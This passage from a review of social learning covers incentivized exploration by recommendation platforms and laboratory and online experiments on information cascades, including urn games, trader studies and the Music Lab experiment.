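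Friends may also pass on how their choices turned out. In *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026) study users who each have an even chance of having privately seen the whole record. If the planner knows which users have seen it, it can recommend to them what they would choose anyway and run its trials on the others. If it doesn't know, a recommendation to try the new option may reach somebody who knows that the old one is good and so has no reason to follow the advice. A planner that gives only advice everyone has reason to follow therefore never runs the trial. Chakarov and colleagues prove that other kinds of message can still produce enough trials in this example, provided that users avoid options that are clearly inferior given what they know, but that in some other cases no message works.

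The planner also benefits when users don't know their exact place in line. Suppose a user in the example knows only that she is equally likely to be second or third, and that the planner always sends the second user to B and the third to whichever option is better. If she hears "B", she may be second, in which case she is testing B for later users and loses 0.05 on average. But she may also be third, in which case B is worth 1 and she gains 0.7 on average. Once she has heard "B", she is only a quarter as likely to be third as second, but the gain is fourteen times the loss, so she follows the advice.

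*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) extends this idea to users who disagree about which options are good and whose beliefs the planner doesn't know. It uses algorithms with low swap regret, meaning that over all the rounds in which the algorithm recommended a given option, no other option would have done much better on average. A user who could be in any of those rounds therefore has little to gain by departing from the advice, whatever she believes.

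The guarantee is approximate, and it requires users to think that every option has some real chance of being the best and that quality changes slowly, if at all. It still holds if users know roughly where they are in the queue. Earlier work gave guarantees even for a person certain of being customer number 113,495, while the guarantee from Ramalingam and colleagues requires her to be unsure by around 500 places in either direction.

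### Launching a new product

In the example with A and B, one trial reveals an option's value. Che and Hörner study a product, such as a film, whose quality becomes known only gradually, as some of its viewers report back. If the platform is fully transparent and the film looks worth slightly less than its price, nobody watches it, so no reports arrive and it stays unwatched even if it is excellent. If the film looks worth trying, people who can wait may prefer to read others' reviews first, which can leave fewer people to write them. The lack of early viewers is known as the cold-start problem.

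Che and Hörner's solution is to recommend the film to some people before there is any evidence for it, which they call "spamming". Their two-period example shows how far a platform can go. The film is worth 1 to a viewer if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and watching it costs c. The probability that it is good is p, which is less than c, so nobody watches without a recommendation. If the film is good, there is a probability ρ that the platform has already received conclusive good news about it, in which case it recommends the film to everyone. If there has been no news, it recommends the film to a share α of users anyway. They will watch it as long as α is no more than

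(1 − c)ρp / (c(1 − ρp) − p(1 − ρ))

The table uses p = 0.45 and c = 0.5. It assumes that an equally large audience follows in the next period and that the platform gives that audience's welfare 90 percent weight.

| Chance that news of a good film would have arrived (ρ) | Largest share the platform can send without news | Chance that the film is good if there is no news | Are trials worth their cost? |
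|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 45% | Yes, but nobody would follow the advice |
| 10% | 31% | 42% | Yes |
| 20% | 47% | 40% | Yes |
| 30% | 57% | 36% | Yes |
| 40% | 64% | 33% | No |

On release day, users know that the platform can't have any evidence yet, so they would ignore its recommendation. As time passes, it becomes more plausible that a recommendation is based on good news, so the platform can recommend the film without such news more often and users will still follow. But the longer no news arrives, the less likely the film is to be good, and eventually further trials are not worthwhile. In the full model, the optimal rate of over-recommendation therefore starts near zero, rises gradually, and drops to zero when the platform's own estimate of the film falls below a threshold.

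The timing depends on the setting. If recommendations are public, like star ratings, the platform posts an undeserved good rating at a random moment and keeps it up until its estimate reaches the threshold. People then try the film more slowly on average. If users can choose when to look, the platform releases no information for a while after the launch, then recommends the film heavily for a short time and gradually tapers off. If people differ in how much they give up to try the film and the platform cannot observe this, full transparency may be the best policy.

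Che and Hörner note that search engines such as Google periodically reshuffle their rankings to give exposure to lesser-known sites, and that many product ratings look inflated. Both observations fit the theory, but inflated ratings are weak evidence for it because, as Che and Hörner acknowledge, sellers often inflate ratings for their own benefit.

### Showing each person part of the record

Immorlica and colleagues, in a March 2026 revision of their paper, propose that the platform show each user real ratings from some earlier users and let her choose, so she doesn't have to trust an unexplained recommendation. The platform decides whose ratings she will see before anyone arrives, so it cannot pick out flattering ones. If she can see a person's rating, she can also see everything that person saw.

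These two rules let her take the ratings at face value. She doesn't have to wonder why earlier people chose as they did, because she can see the information they based their choices on. In effect, she sees the complete history of a smaller platform whose only users are the people on her list.

Small focus groups try the options first, and each member sees only the ratings of earlier members of the same group. Take songs X and Y again, which 60 and 50 percent of listeners would finish. Suppose that listeners expect a 50 percent chance of finishing an untried song and choose Y when the two look equally good. In a group of two, the first listener abandons Y half the time, and the second then tries X. A thousand such groups produce about 500 plays of X and 1,500 of Y, which is enough to identify the better song with near certainty. Everyone else then sees the combined ratings from all the groups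 and plays X. The groups finish about 150 fewer plays than if they had all played X, but this loss happens only once, whereas a platform locked into Y keeps losing finished plays.

The groups serve the same purpose as early independent choosers in the classic model, but bad luck within them is what produces the trials. Immorlica and colleagues show two ways in which this can fail:

- If everyone can see the first few users, who might be celebrities, their luck influences every group in the same direction, and the whole platform may settle on the worse option.
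- If reviews arrive late, the first members of a group all try the favourite separately. By the time their ratings appear, the group may be so sure of the favourite that nobody in it tries anything else.

Sharing among family and friends does little harm if their circles are small and mostly separate.

Focus groups alone are wasteful because the platform must fix their number in advance, without knowing how much the options differ. A second layer of users, called group aggregators, partly solves this. Each aggregator sees the results of one set of focus groups. If one option is much better, every set shows it, and all the aggregators choose it. If the options are close, luck makes A look better in some sets and B in others, so some aggregators choose A and others choose B, which produces more trials of both. The extra exploration therefore happens only when it is useful, although the platform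 never changes its plan.

Adding more layers in the same way would require an exponentially growing number of focus groups. Immorlica and colleagues avoid this by interlacing the layers. Groups in one layer share most of the older data but see different parts of the newest, so chance still affects them differently. For a million users, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the total loss is about 10,000 with focus groups alone, 2,700 with one layer of aggregators and 1,000 with the interlaced design. No algorithm can do substantially better than the interlaced design in the worst case, even if it can order people what to choose.

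The interlaced design is far from practical because, with the constants in the proof, a platform with a million users would need hundreds of millions of groups in each layer. The focus groups are more realistic, and the paper simulates only those. The loss from getting people to explore is acceptable when a few ratings can override users' initial beliefs, but it rises quickly as those beliefs become stronger.

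The design also doesn't require users to reason perfectly. They may be optimistic, pessimistic or inconsistent, and the platform need not know their biases. But once a user has seen enough ratings of an option, her estimate must be within 1/(16√n) of their average, where n is the number of ratings. With 100 ratings, that is about 0.6 of a percentage point. She must also be willing to give an untried option some minimum credit.

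Two friends comparing their screens may notice different scores for the same restaurant. Immorlica and colleagues reply that averages will rarely differ much once the lists are long, and that the platform can put people who know each other in the same group. They also argue that their method should be compared with a bare recommendation, which shows users no evidence. Full disclosure would be more open, but it brings back the failure of the greedy rule. If a new restaurant opens, the platform can restart the procedure with a moderate loss in performance.

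### When tastes differ

All these schemes are harder to design when users want different things. If everyone has the same taste, finding one very good option is enough. *Balanced Social Learning* (2026) examines the conflict between speed and balance when tastes differ. A society that learns fast soon becomes confident about one option, but people with other tastes also need to know about the alternatives. If people always learn the value of an option they try often enough, the only lasting loss comes from learning about too few of the good options.

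A platform may also not know a user's taste, so it cannot tell which recommendation she would accept. In *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (Kalvit, Slivkins and Gur, 2024), the platform sends a message whose meaning is fixed and published, so each user can work out her own best choice. For example, a message might recommend one film to people who like horror and another to everyone else. The message can also include supporting information, which partly answers the complaint that advice comes without reasons.

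The planner chooses its message by posterior sampling. It draws one possible description of the options at random, giving more likely descriptions a higher chance, and bases its message on that description as if it were true. Uncertain options get tried because they sometimes look best in the description drawn. Users have reason to follow the advice once the planner has a sufficiently varied initial set of data, and the amount it needs does not grow with the number of users. The planner still has to get that data, for instance by paying people.

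Li, Cheng and Dai (2026), in *Incentivized Exploration with Stochastic Covariates*, study the case where the best option depends on user characteristics that the platform can see. In their method, the platform first recommends whatever looks best for each user until one product has enough data. After that, it occasionally recommends a product with too little data, and otherwise recommends the one that looks best given the data so far.

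In the second stage, the probability of recommending a product other than the apparent best is

1 / (K + γ × gap)

where K is the number of products, the gap is how much worse the product is expected to be for this user, and γ rises as the predictions improve. With ten products and γ = 100, a product that looks 0.1 worse has a 5 percent chance and one that looks 0.4 worse has a 2 percent chance. At γ = 1,000, the first figure falls to 0.9 percent.

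Li and colleagues assume that users will follow a recommendation whose expected result is slightly worse than the best alternative, up to a limit that the researchers compare to a credit balance of trust. The higher the limit, the shorter the first stage can be. The researchers also applied the method to choosing doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The ethical objection is much stronger in medicine, because a recommendation that is only slightly worse on average may seriously harm some patients.

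### When the platform has aims of its own

The condition for following the advice depends on what the user knows, not on why the platform wants her to try B, so it applies equally to a company that earns a commission on B. Suppose the company knows what both options are worth, and users know only the original odds and the company's rule. The company could recommend B in every case except two ninths of those in which A is worth 0.6 and B is worth nothing. Across many pairs of options like these, 92 percent of users would be told to take B, although B is better in only 25 percent of cases. Even so, no user could expect to do better by ignoring the advice. Users would get 0.30 on average, the same as with no platform, while an honest platform with the same knowledge would give them 0.475.

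Che and Hörner reply that competition may align a company's aims with users' welfare. If platforms charge membership fees and cover many products of different ages, a member who tests a new film also benefits from other people's tests of older ones. A platform that offered less than the greatest total benefit would then lose members to a rival. This argument fits subscription services better than platforms that earn money from commissions or advertising. Selective disclosure protects users more directly, because a platform that must choose in advance whose ratings each person sees cannot hide the bad ones afterwards.

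A company may also explore too little. *Optimal Exploration of New Products under Assortment Decisions* (2026) points out that a new product takes up space that could go to an established one with reliable revenue. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a monopoly platform whose users discover their tastes by trying things. In one case, the platform keeps showing users what they already know, so they learn little about their own tastes, and famous artists and blockbusters stay overexposed even when the alternatives are better or more profitable.

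## Laboratory tests with people who guess in sequence

In laboratory experiments on cascades, the researcher hands out the private signals and so knows when people ignore them. Most use a version of the same game, in which people take turns guessing which of two urns the researcher has picked.

### The urn game

Anderson and Holt introduced the game in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). It uses six players, a monitor, a die and two urns. Urn A holds two light balls and one dark, and urn B holds one light and two dark.

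1. The monitor rolls the die out of sight. On a 1, 2 or 3 she empties urn A into an unmarked bag, and otherwise she uses urn B.
2. The players take turns in a random order. Each draws one ball in private, looks at its colour and puts it back.
3. The player tells the monitor which urn she thinks is in use. The monitor announces the guess to everyone, but not the colour of the ball.
4. After the sixth guess, the monitor reveals the urn and credits everyone who guessed correctly.

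The group plays 15 rounds, each with a new roll of the die and a new order of players. The ball each player draws is a private signal that is correct two thirds of the time. If the first two players both guess A, the basic model predicts that the third will also guess A, even if she draws a dark ball, which is evidence against A.

Anderson and Holt ran the game with 72 undergraduates, who earned two dollars for each correct guess. In 56 rounds, the earlier guesses outweighed the evidence of a later player's own ball. Cascades formed in 41 of these rounds, and some settled on the wrong urn because the early draws were misleading. If players reason as the model assumes and follow their own ball when undecided, one cascade in five should be wrong. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006) report results close to that figure in *Information Cascades*, from sessions that closely followed the same procedure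 with students and financial traders. Players in those sessions had good reason to ignore their own ball and did so 245 times, but 55 of those guesses were wrong.

The figure of 41 out of 56 overstates how well the theory fits. In Anderson and Holt's data, players whose ball contradicted an established cascade guessed against the cascade more than a quarter of the time. Each round had only six players, so it usually ended before anyone could see how such a departure affected later guesses.

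### What happens in longer lines

In *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues ran the game with lines of 20 and 40 students, mostly at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used one pair of urns whose signals were 56 percent accurate and another whose signals were 67 percent accurate. They counted a cascade as starting when one urn led by two guesses and as ending when somebody guessed the other urn.

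| Signal accuracy | Players in line | Sequences | Sequences with a single unbroken cascade | Cascades per sequence | Average length in guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 56% | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 67% | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 67% | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

Cascades formed, broke and formed again, whereas the basic model predicts one cascade per sequence, lasting about 17 guesses in the shorter sequences and 37 in the longer ones. In 84 percent of the breaks, the person who broke the cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted it.

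This pattern tends to correct errors. With a signal accuracy of 67 percent, two thirds of the players in a wrong cascade draw a ball that contradicts it, compared with one third in a correct cascade, so wrong cascades break sooner. Wrong cascades are also more likely to reverse after breaking. Across the four groups of sequences, the next cascade was wrong less than 6 percent of the time after a correct one broke, but correct more than 21 percent of the time after a wrong one broke.

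How much it helps when cascades break depends on how accurate the signals are. In the lines of 40 people with 67 percent accurate signals, 1.3 percent of broken correct cascades were followed by a wrong one, and 20 percent of broken wrong cascades were followed by a correct one. If those rates continued, about 94 percent of cascades would eventually be correct, compared with 80 percent if the first cascade lasted forever. With 56 percent accurate signals, the corresponding figures are 63 and 61 percent. In two of the 322 sequences, every guess was wrong.

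Stronger signals also make cascades last longer. In one extra session, where signals were 75 percent accurate, 28 of 30 sequences of 20 players contained a single unbroken cascade. So cascades broke often in the other sessions partly because each player's signal was weaker.

### A model of people who make mistakes

In the basic model, nobody ever breaks a cascade, so the model gives players no guidance on what to conclude when somebody does. Goeree and colleagues explain their results with a model called quantal response equilibrium. It assumes that people make mistakes, that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones, and that everyone takes this into account when interpreting other people's guesses. If π is the probability that urn A is in use, given everything a player has seen, then

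chance of guessing A = 1 / (1 + exp(λ × (1 − 2π)))

λ measures how carefully people choose. At λ = 0 they guess at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always making the best guess. The researchers estimated λ at about 6.1 from all their sessions. At that value, a player who thinks A has a 51 percent chance of being right guesses B 47 percent of the time. This falls to 11 percent when A has a 67 percent chance and to less than 1 percent when it has a 90 percent chance.

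Suppose the signal accuracy is 67 percent and the first two players guess A. Either guess could have been a mistake, so the social belief in A is only 69 percent. A third player who draws a dark ball believes A is 53 percent likely and guesses B about 40 percent of the time. If she draws a light ball, she guesses B only 2 percent of the time. Overall, she guesses B 28 percent of the time if the first two players were wrong and 15 percent of the time if they were right. If she does guess B, the social belief in A drops to 55 percent, and the next player has good reason to use his own ball.

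Because guesses always depend a little on private signals, they never stop revealing information, and the social belief approaches certainty in the long run. Mistakes help a line escape a wrong cascade, as independent choosers do in the theory of Peres and colleagues. Individual players still make occasional mistakes after the group has learned the answer.

Mistakes alone do not explain all the data. When a player's ball exactly cancelled out the earlier guesses, the model predicts that she would follow it half the time, but players did so 85 percent of the time. Goeree and colleagues therefore let players in the model count their own signal as if it were α signals. They estimated α at 2.46, which means players treated a ball that was 67 percent accurate as if it were 85 percent accurate. This change improved the model's fit far more than allowing players to misjudge how careful the others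 were. This overweighting speeds up the group's learning, as overconfidence can in the basic model.

### The dispute over how badly people learn from others

Economists disagree about the size of this overweighting. Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 urn-game experiments and devised a test that does not assume players are rational. He grouped guesses made in the same version of the game, after the same earlier guesses and with the same private signal. For each group, he compared how often contradicting the private signal would have been correct with how often players contradicted it.

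People who judged the evidence correctly would contradict their own signal whenever doing so was right more than half the time. In Weizsäcker's data, the share of players who did so reached half only when the chance of being right reached 68 percent. When contradicting the signal was the better choice, only 44 percent of players did it.

In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's article, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) re-estimated these figures from 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. About 95 percent of the data were the same as his, so the main difference was the method. Weizsäcker had estimated the value of each choice from the urns and balls that happened to come up in the experiments, although the experimenters had told the players the actual chances.

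Some situations occurred only a dozen or so times, which is few enough for Weizsäcker's method to misjudge players. Suppose contradicting one's signal in a certain situation is right 45 percent of the time, so players should follow their signal. If the situation occurs 12 times, there is a 26 percent chance that contradicting the signal would have been right more than half the time. The method would then count players who sensibly followed their signal as having failed to learn from others. In four versions of the game, it even implied that the first player, who has no earlier guesses to consider, should go against her own ball.

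Ziegelmeyer and colleagues tested Weizsäcker's method on simulated players who interpret other people's guesses correctly and choose with some error. In one simulation, when players should have contradicted their signal, they did so 88 percent of the time, but the method estimated 61 percent. In a simulation with more careless players, the method made it look as if they contradicted their signal only when the chance of being right reached about 66 percent. That is almost the same as Weizsäcker's finding for real people, although the simulated players had no bias towards their own signals.

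Using the true signal accuracies, the comment found that half the real players contradicted their signal when doing so had a 61 percent chance of being right, or odds of about 1.6 to 1. Players made the better choice 60 percent of the time when that meant following others, and 92 percent of the time when it meant following their own signal.

Players earned 87 percent of the possible payoff where they should have followed others and 93 percent where they should have followed their own signal, a smaller gap than the one between the figures above. Many of the mistakes cost players little money, because a player who sticks with her own ball when the odds against it are 55 to 45 still wins 45 percent of the time, about four fifths as often as with the better guess.

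Both analyses find that players misjudge the evidence and rely too much on their own signals. Both also find that players do worse when earlier guesses contradict their signal, even when the stakes are the same. The analyses differ on how costly the mistakes are and on why players do better when the earlier guesses all agree. Weizsäcker thought such evidence was easier to interpret, whereas the comment attributes the improvement to the evidence's greater value.

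The comment also mentions an experiment by the same three economists with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias nearly disappeared. *Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment by De Filippis and colleagues (2022), which found that people overweight their own signal only when it conflicts with what others chose.

### Professional traders

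Most players in these experiments are students, who may be worse at judging other people's decisions than people who do it for a living. Alevy and colleagues compared 55 professionals from the floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, an exchange for futures and options, with 54 students at the University of Maryland. The professionals earned four dollars for a correct guess and the students earned one.

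When the evidence from earlier guesses outweighed a player's own ball, 61 percent of students ignored the ball, compared with 49 percent of traders. The traders looked less rational by this measure, but the two groups' rates of correct guesses did not differ significantly. This is partly because the first two traders in a line made more mistakes than the first two students. After two guesses of A, a third trader with a ball for B could put the probability of A at only 51 percent, while a student could put it at 59 percent. Relying on their own ball was therefore a reasonable response to other traders' noisier guesses, but only an analysis that allows for mistakes would show this.

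The traders, unlike the students, were also more willing to ignore their own signal when the people ahead of them had reasoned well in earlier rounds. Between the first three rounds and the last three, the rate at which traders joined wrong cascades fell from 13 to 2 percent, and the rate at which they joined correct ones rose from 24 to 46 percent. The students' rates did not change significantly.

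In half of the design, urn A held six light balls and one dark ball, and urn B held five light and two dark. Drawing a dark ball doubles the odds that the urn is B, while drawing a light ball raises the odds that it is A by only a fifth, so one dark ball outweighs three light ones. In these sessions, the traders got 8 of their 66 cascade decisions wrong, and the students got 25 of their 99 wrong.

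Both groups found it hard to weigh signals of unequal strength. When the side with more signals was not the one with stronger evidence, players made the choice that follows from Bayes' rule only 44 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent in other cases. Many seemed to be counting signals or going only by the ball they had drawn, which gives the right answer in much of the standard game.

Among the 28 traders who answered questions about their work, day traders were much more likely to join cascades than those who held positions overnight. The group was small, and the game paid a fixed amount for a correct guess, while in real markets prices respond to trades.

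### Games in which people can copy too much

The standard urn game cannot reveal excessive copying. When one urn leads by two guesses, a player should follow the crowd. When it leads by one, a player whose ball suggests the other urn has equal evidence for both, so copying does not reduce her chance of being right. When the guesses are level, there is no majority to copy. Any systematic error must therefore be following others too little, as Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck point out in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*.

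In one experiment, 195 people at University College London played a game in which errors can go either way. Players decide whether to invest in a project, knowing only a private signal that is 70 percent accurate and how many people have invested so far. They do not know how many declined or their own place in line. Shoppers looking at a download counter are in a similar position. The participants, in groups of 3, 10 and 19, stated what they would do for every possible count and both signals.

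A count of zero may mean that everyone so far has turned the project down, or that nobody has had a chance to invest yet. A player with a good signal should therefore invest even at zero, however the others play. The incentive is tiny in theory, because if everyone in a group of 19 plays perfectly, a count of zero almost exactly cancels a good signal. A player with a bad signal should invest once the count reaches a threshold that depends on the size of the group.

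| Group size | Count at which everyone should invest | Invested at zero with a good signal | Invested with a bad signal once the count reached the threshold | Correct decisions in theory | Correct decisions in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71% | 86% | 72% | 66% |
| 10 | 4 | 46% | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| 19 | 7 | 41% | 55% | 75% | 63% |

In the two larger groups, most players with a good signal ignored it when they saw a count of zero. Because others were also reluctant to invest, a count of zero was weaker evidence against the project than the theory predicts. In the group of 19, investing on a good signal after seeing a count of zero would have been right about 59 percent of the time. Players also ignored high counts too often when their own signal was bad. Cavatorta and colleagues conclude that overweighting one's own signal is not a general feature of how people learn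 from others.

Players who ignored the counter and followed their own signal would have been right 70 percent of the time, so on average all three groups did worse with the counter than they could have done without it. Most of the loss came from good projects. When the project was good, players in the group of 19 invested 49 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if they had followed their private signals.

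In theory, showing people only how many others have adopted something should favour adoption, so a health agency worried about an unproven treatment might decide not to publish how many doctors use it. In the laboratory, such a count discouraged adoption. However, players in the largest group had to fill in a table of 38 hypothetical choices every round, which may have encouraged simple rules such as investing only when the count looked high.

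Another way to detect excessive copying is to let several people choose at once. Agranov and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which people choose in groups of four, after seeing the choices of everyone in earlier groups. Suppose each choice fully reveals how strongly a person believes in an option. The four people in the second group have all seen the same four choices, so adding up their choices counts the first group's information four times. Someone in the third group should therefore subtract three times the first group's choices from the second group's total, which in effect means moving away from the earliest choices.

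Players in the experiment rarely did this, and on average they would have done much better using only their own information. They made the double-counting error of naive herding, which the standard urn game cannot detect.

### When copying helps although it adds no information

Double counting suggests that people would guess best if they saw the raw evidence without other people's interpretations of it. Agranov and colleagues tested this with groups of eight people who all guessed at the same time in each of 20 rounds, instead of once each in sequence. The urn held six balls of one colour and four of the other, and each player received a new draw after each round's guess. In one version, players saw everyone's draws. In another, they also saw everyone's past guesses. The guesses added no information about the urn, so a player who counted the draws correctly would do equally well in both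 versions.

Players who saw both the draws and the guesses were correct about 5 percentage points more often than players who saw only the draws, and they agreed with one another more. The advantage came mostly from rounds in which the draws were nearly balanced. In those rounds, players who also saw the guesses chose the more frequently drawn colour 79 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for players who saw only the draws. When the draws clearly favoured one colour, players paid little attention to what others did.

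People make mistakes when they weigh a long list of draws, and other people's guesses help correct them. If seven other players each identify the leading colour 73 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of them is right 91 percent of the time. Real mistakes are not fully independent, especially once players start copying one another, so the gain is smaller. Players with higher and lower scores on a short intelligence test both used others' guesses, and in both groups those who relied on them more when the draws were nearly balanced did better.

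The evidence for the 5-point gain is fairly weak, because the difference is only marginally significant, with a standard error of nearly 3 points. All 82 people who saw only the draws took part online, while about half the sessions with both draws and guesses were in a laboratory. But the laboratory and online sessions with both draws and guesses had very similar results, so the setting is less likely to explain the difference. An earlier experiment with pairs of players found no significant gain from seeing the other player's guesses, perhaps because one person's guess does little to correct another's.

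This result is consistent with the theory of cascades. In that theory, copying does harm because it hides private signals, but here the draws were public whatever anyone guessed. In versions where players saw the others' guesses but not their draws, they did better than people working alone and worse than people who saw all the draws. In these versions, groups of eight learned no faster than groups of four, although they had twice as many draws between them.

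### From the urn to real choices

The urn game is a good way to separate learning from other reasons people act alike. A player earns the same amount for a correct guess whatever the others do, and the right answer is the same for everyone. When a player guesses against her own ball, the most likely reason is that she has learned something from the earlier guesses, although a wish to fit in could still play a part.

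These experiments are much less useful for estimating how often cascades occur outside the laboratory. The share of 20-person sequences with an unbroken cascade rose from 4 to 93 percent as the accuracy of private signals rose from 56 to 75 percent, and nobody knows how accurate the private signals of diners or music listeners are. The experimenter also tells players exactly how reliable their signal is and that everyone else's is equally reliable, while real customers have to guess. A diner who sticks with her own opinion of a restaurant may be overweighting it, or she may reasonably suspect that the people in line have different tastes.

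The small stakes may also lead people to make more errors than they would when choosing a surgeon or a house. In the example with two guesses of A and a dark ball, choosing B instead of A would cost a player about six cents at the rates Goeree and colleagues paid. But the traders, who played for four times as much as the students, still made many mistakes.

The game also leaves out most of what a platform does. Everyone must guess, both options are always in view, and players learn who was right only after the last guess. In the basic version, the monitor reads out every earlier guess in order. No software selects which guesses the next player hears or puts the more popular urn at the top of a list.

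## Online experiments that show people what is popular

Online experiments can include rankings, which the urn game lacks. They usually concern matters of taste, such as songs, where there is no correct answer against which to judge people's choices. Researchers instead compare those choices with each option's intrinsic appeal, which is how often people choose it when they cannot see what others chose.

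### The Music Lab experiment

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, asked why hit songs do so much better than average songs when experts so often fail to predict them. They built a website, Music Lab, where visitors could hear 48 songs and download the ones they liked. The bands were so little known that a college radio DJ and a music editor recognised none of them. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited through a website popular with American teenagers.

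The software sent a fifth of the visitors to an "independent" world, which showed only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest evenly among eight "influence" worlds, which also showed how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads. Visitors had to listen to a song and rate it before they could download it. Because the influence worlds had the same songs and randomly assigned visitors, any large difference between them had to come from chance events that later visitors amplified.

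Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The unranked version had 7,149 people and showed the songs in a grid, in a random order for each visitor. The ranked version had 7,192 people and showed the songs in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the influence worlds. Each influence world had about 700 visitors and each independent world about 1,400.

A song's success is its market share m, its fraction of all downloads in its world. The Gini coefficient measures inequality between the songs. For S songs, it is

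G = (1/2S) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |mᵢ − mⱼ|

This is 0 if all songs have equal shares and close to 1 if one song gets every download.

Unpredictability measures how much a song's market share varies between worlds. For each song, the researchers averaged the difference in market share across all 28 pairs of influence worlds. A song with 10 percent of downloads in one world and 4 percent in another contributes six percentage points for that pair. The overall figure is the average for the 48 songs. To find out how much worlds would differ by chance alone, they split the independent world into random halves 1,000 times and compared the halves.

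### More unequal and harder to predict

Salganik and Watts (2009) report in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* that success was more unequal in all sixteen influence worlds, where people could see what was popular, than among people choosing independently.

| | No counts | Counts, unranked | Counts, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Gini coefficient | about 0.19 | about 0.34 | about 0.50 |
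| Range across the eight influence worlds | | 0.28–0.42 | 0.45–0.56 |
| Average gap in market share between two random songs | 0.8 points | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |
| Chance that a visitor played the most downloaded song | | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor played a mid-ranked song | | about 7% | about 5% |

The influence worlds also differed from one another by more than chance would explain. Ranking the songs raised unpredictability by about another 50 percent, although the evidence for this increase is weaker (p ≈ 0.06). The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The most appealing songs had the least predictable market shares.

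Download counts also create an information externality. Salganik and Watts point out that the more visitors rely on a count, the less it shows about what they would have liked on their own.

They repeated the ranked version with 2,930 people who were older and more international. Inequality was similar, but outcomes were more predictable. These visitors played about twice as many songs each, 7.2 on average instead of 3.5, so an appealing song was less likely to go unheard. Their tastes also differed, with a correlation of only 0.37 between the songs' appeal to this group and to the earlier one. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight earlier ranked worlds, but fifth and sixth in the two new influence worlds. A song's intrinsic appeal therefore depends on the audience, and a song that a crowd seems to have neglected may simply suit other people.

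### False popularity

If early luck can make a song a hit, a false download count might too. Salganik and Watts tested this in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants. In two worlds, they let downloads accumulate for a while and then reversed the chart, so that the most downloaded song swapped its count and position with the least downloaded, the second with the 47th, and so on. Later downloads added to these false totals.

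For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the most appealing songs recovered. Among the later half of the visitors who saw the inverted chart, the song that had been top before the swap had 99 downloads in one world, against 58 for the song that replaced it. In the other world the two were nearly level, at 75 and 74. By then the displaced song had overcome both a low count and a place at the bottom of a long page.

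### Why a false lead can shrink

According to van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, a worse option can keep its lead only if the next person chooses it with a probability at least as high as its share of the choices so far. If 95 percent of people have chosen A and 80 percent of newcomers choose it, A's share falls even though most newcomers are still copying.

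Suppose only 15 percent of people would choose A on their own, but by accident 95 of the first 100 do. Let newcomers divide their attention between the crowd and their own taste, with weight w on the crowd:

chance of choosing A = w × (A's share so far) + (1 − w) × 0.15

With w at one half, the next person chooses A with probability 55 percent, and A's lead starts to shrink. The gap between A's share and 15 percent halves each time the total number of choices quadruples, so A loses its majority after about 520 choices. With w at 0.9, this takes about 390,000 choices. Under this rule, the lead is permanent only if people ignore their own taste completely, but strong influence can make it last longer than any experiment. In the basic cascade model, everyone follows a lead of two, so the condition for lock-in always holds.

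Van de Rijt checked the condition against earlier experiments. In each row of the table, researchers or chance had made an option popular even though it was equal to or worse than the alternative.

| Experiment | Share of earlier choices for the option | Share of people who then chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the length of lines, with everyone else giving a wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| The same, with one other person answering correctly | 87.5% | 9% |
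| Urn game, with a large majority for the wrong urn | 90% | 77% |
| Urn game, with a smaller majority for the wrong urn | 64% | 57% |
| Signing a petition with over a million signatures or one with under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Rating two identical wines | 100% | 66% |

In every case, people were influenced by the majority they saw, but never enough to sustain it. The psychologist Solomon Asch's line-matching experiments are famous as evidence of conformity, but a sequence of people who behaved this way would soon be giving the right answer.

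### Music Lab in two halves

To look for the same movement in Music Lab, van de Rijt divided the downloads in each influence world into an earlier and a later half, and measured how closely the song ranking in each half matched the ranking in the independent world. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues recalculated these figures in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) as a benchmark for a version of the experiment with AI agents. The last column gives van de Rijt's estimate of the correlation if visitors in the later half had chosen independently. This estimate is below 1 because a few dozen downloads per song are a noisy measure of appeal.

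| Version | Earlier half | Later half | Later half if choices were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unranked | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Ranked | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The match improved in 15 of the 16 worlds. The exception was a ranked world, where a song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that came first in all the other worlds.

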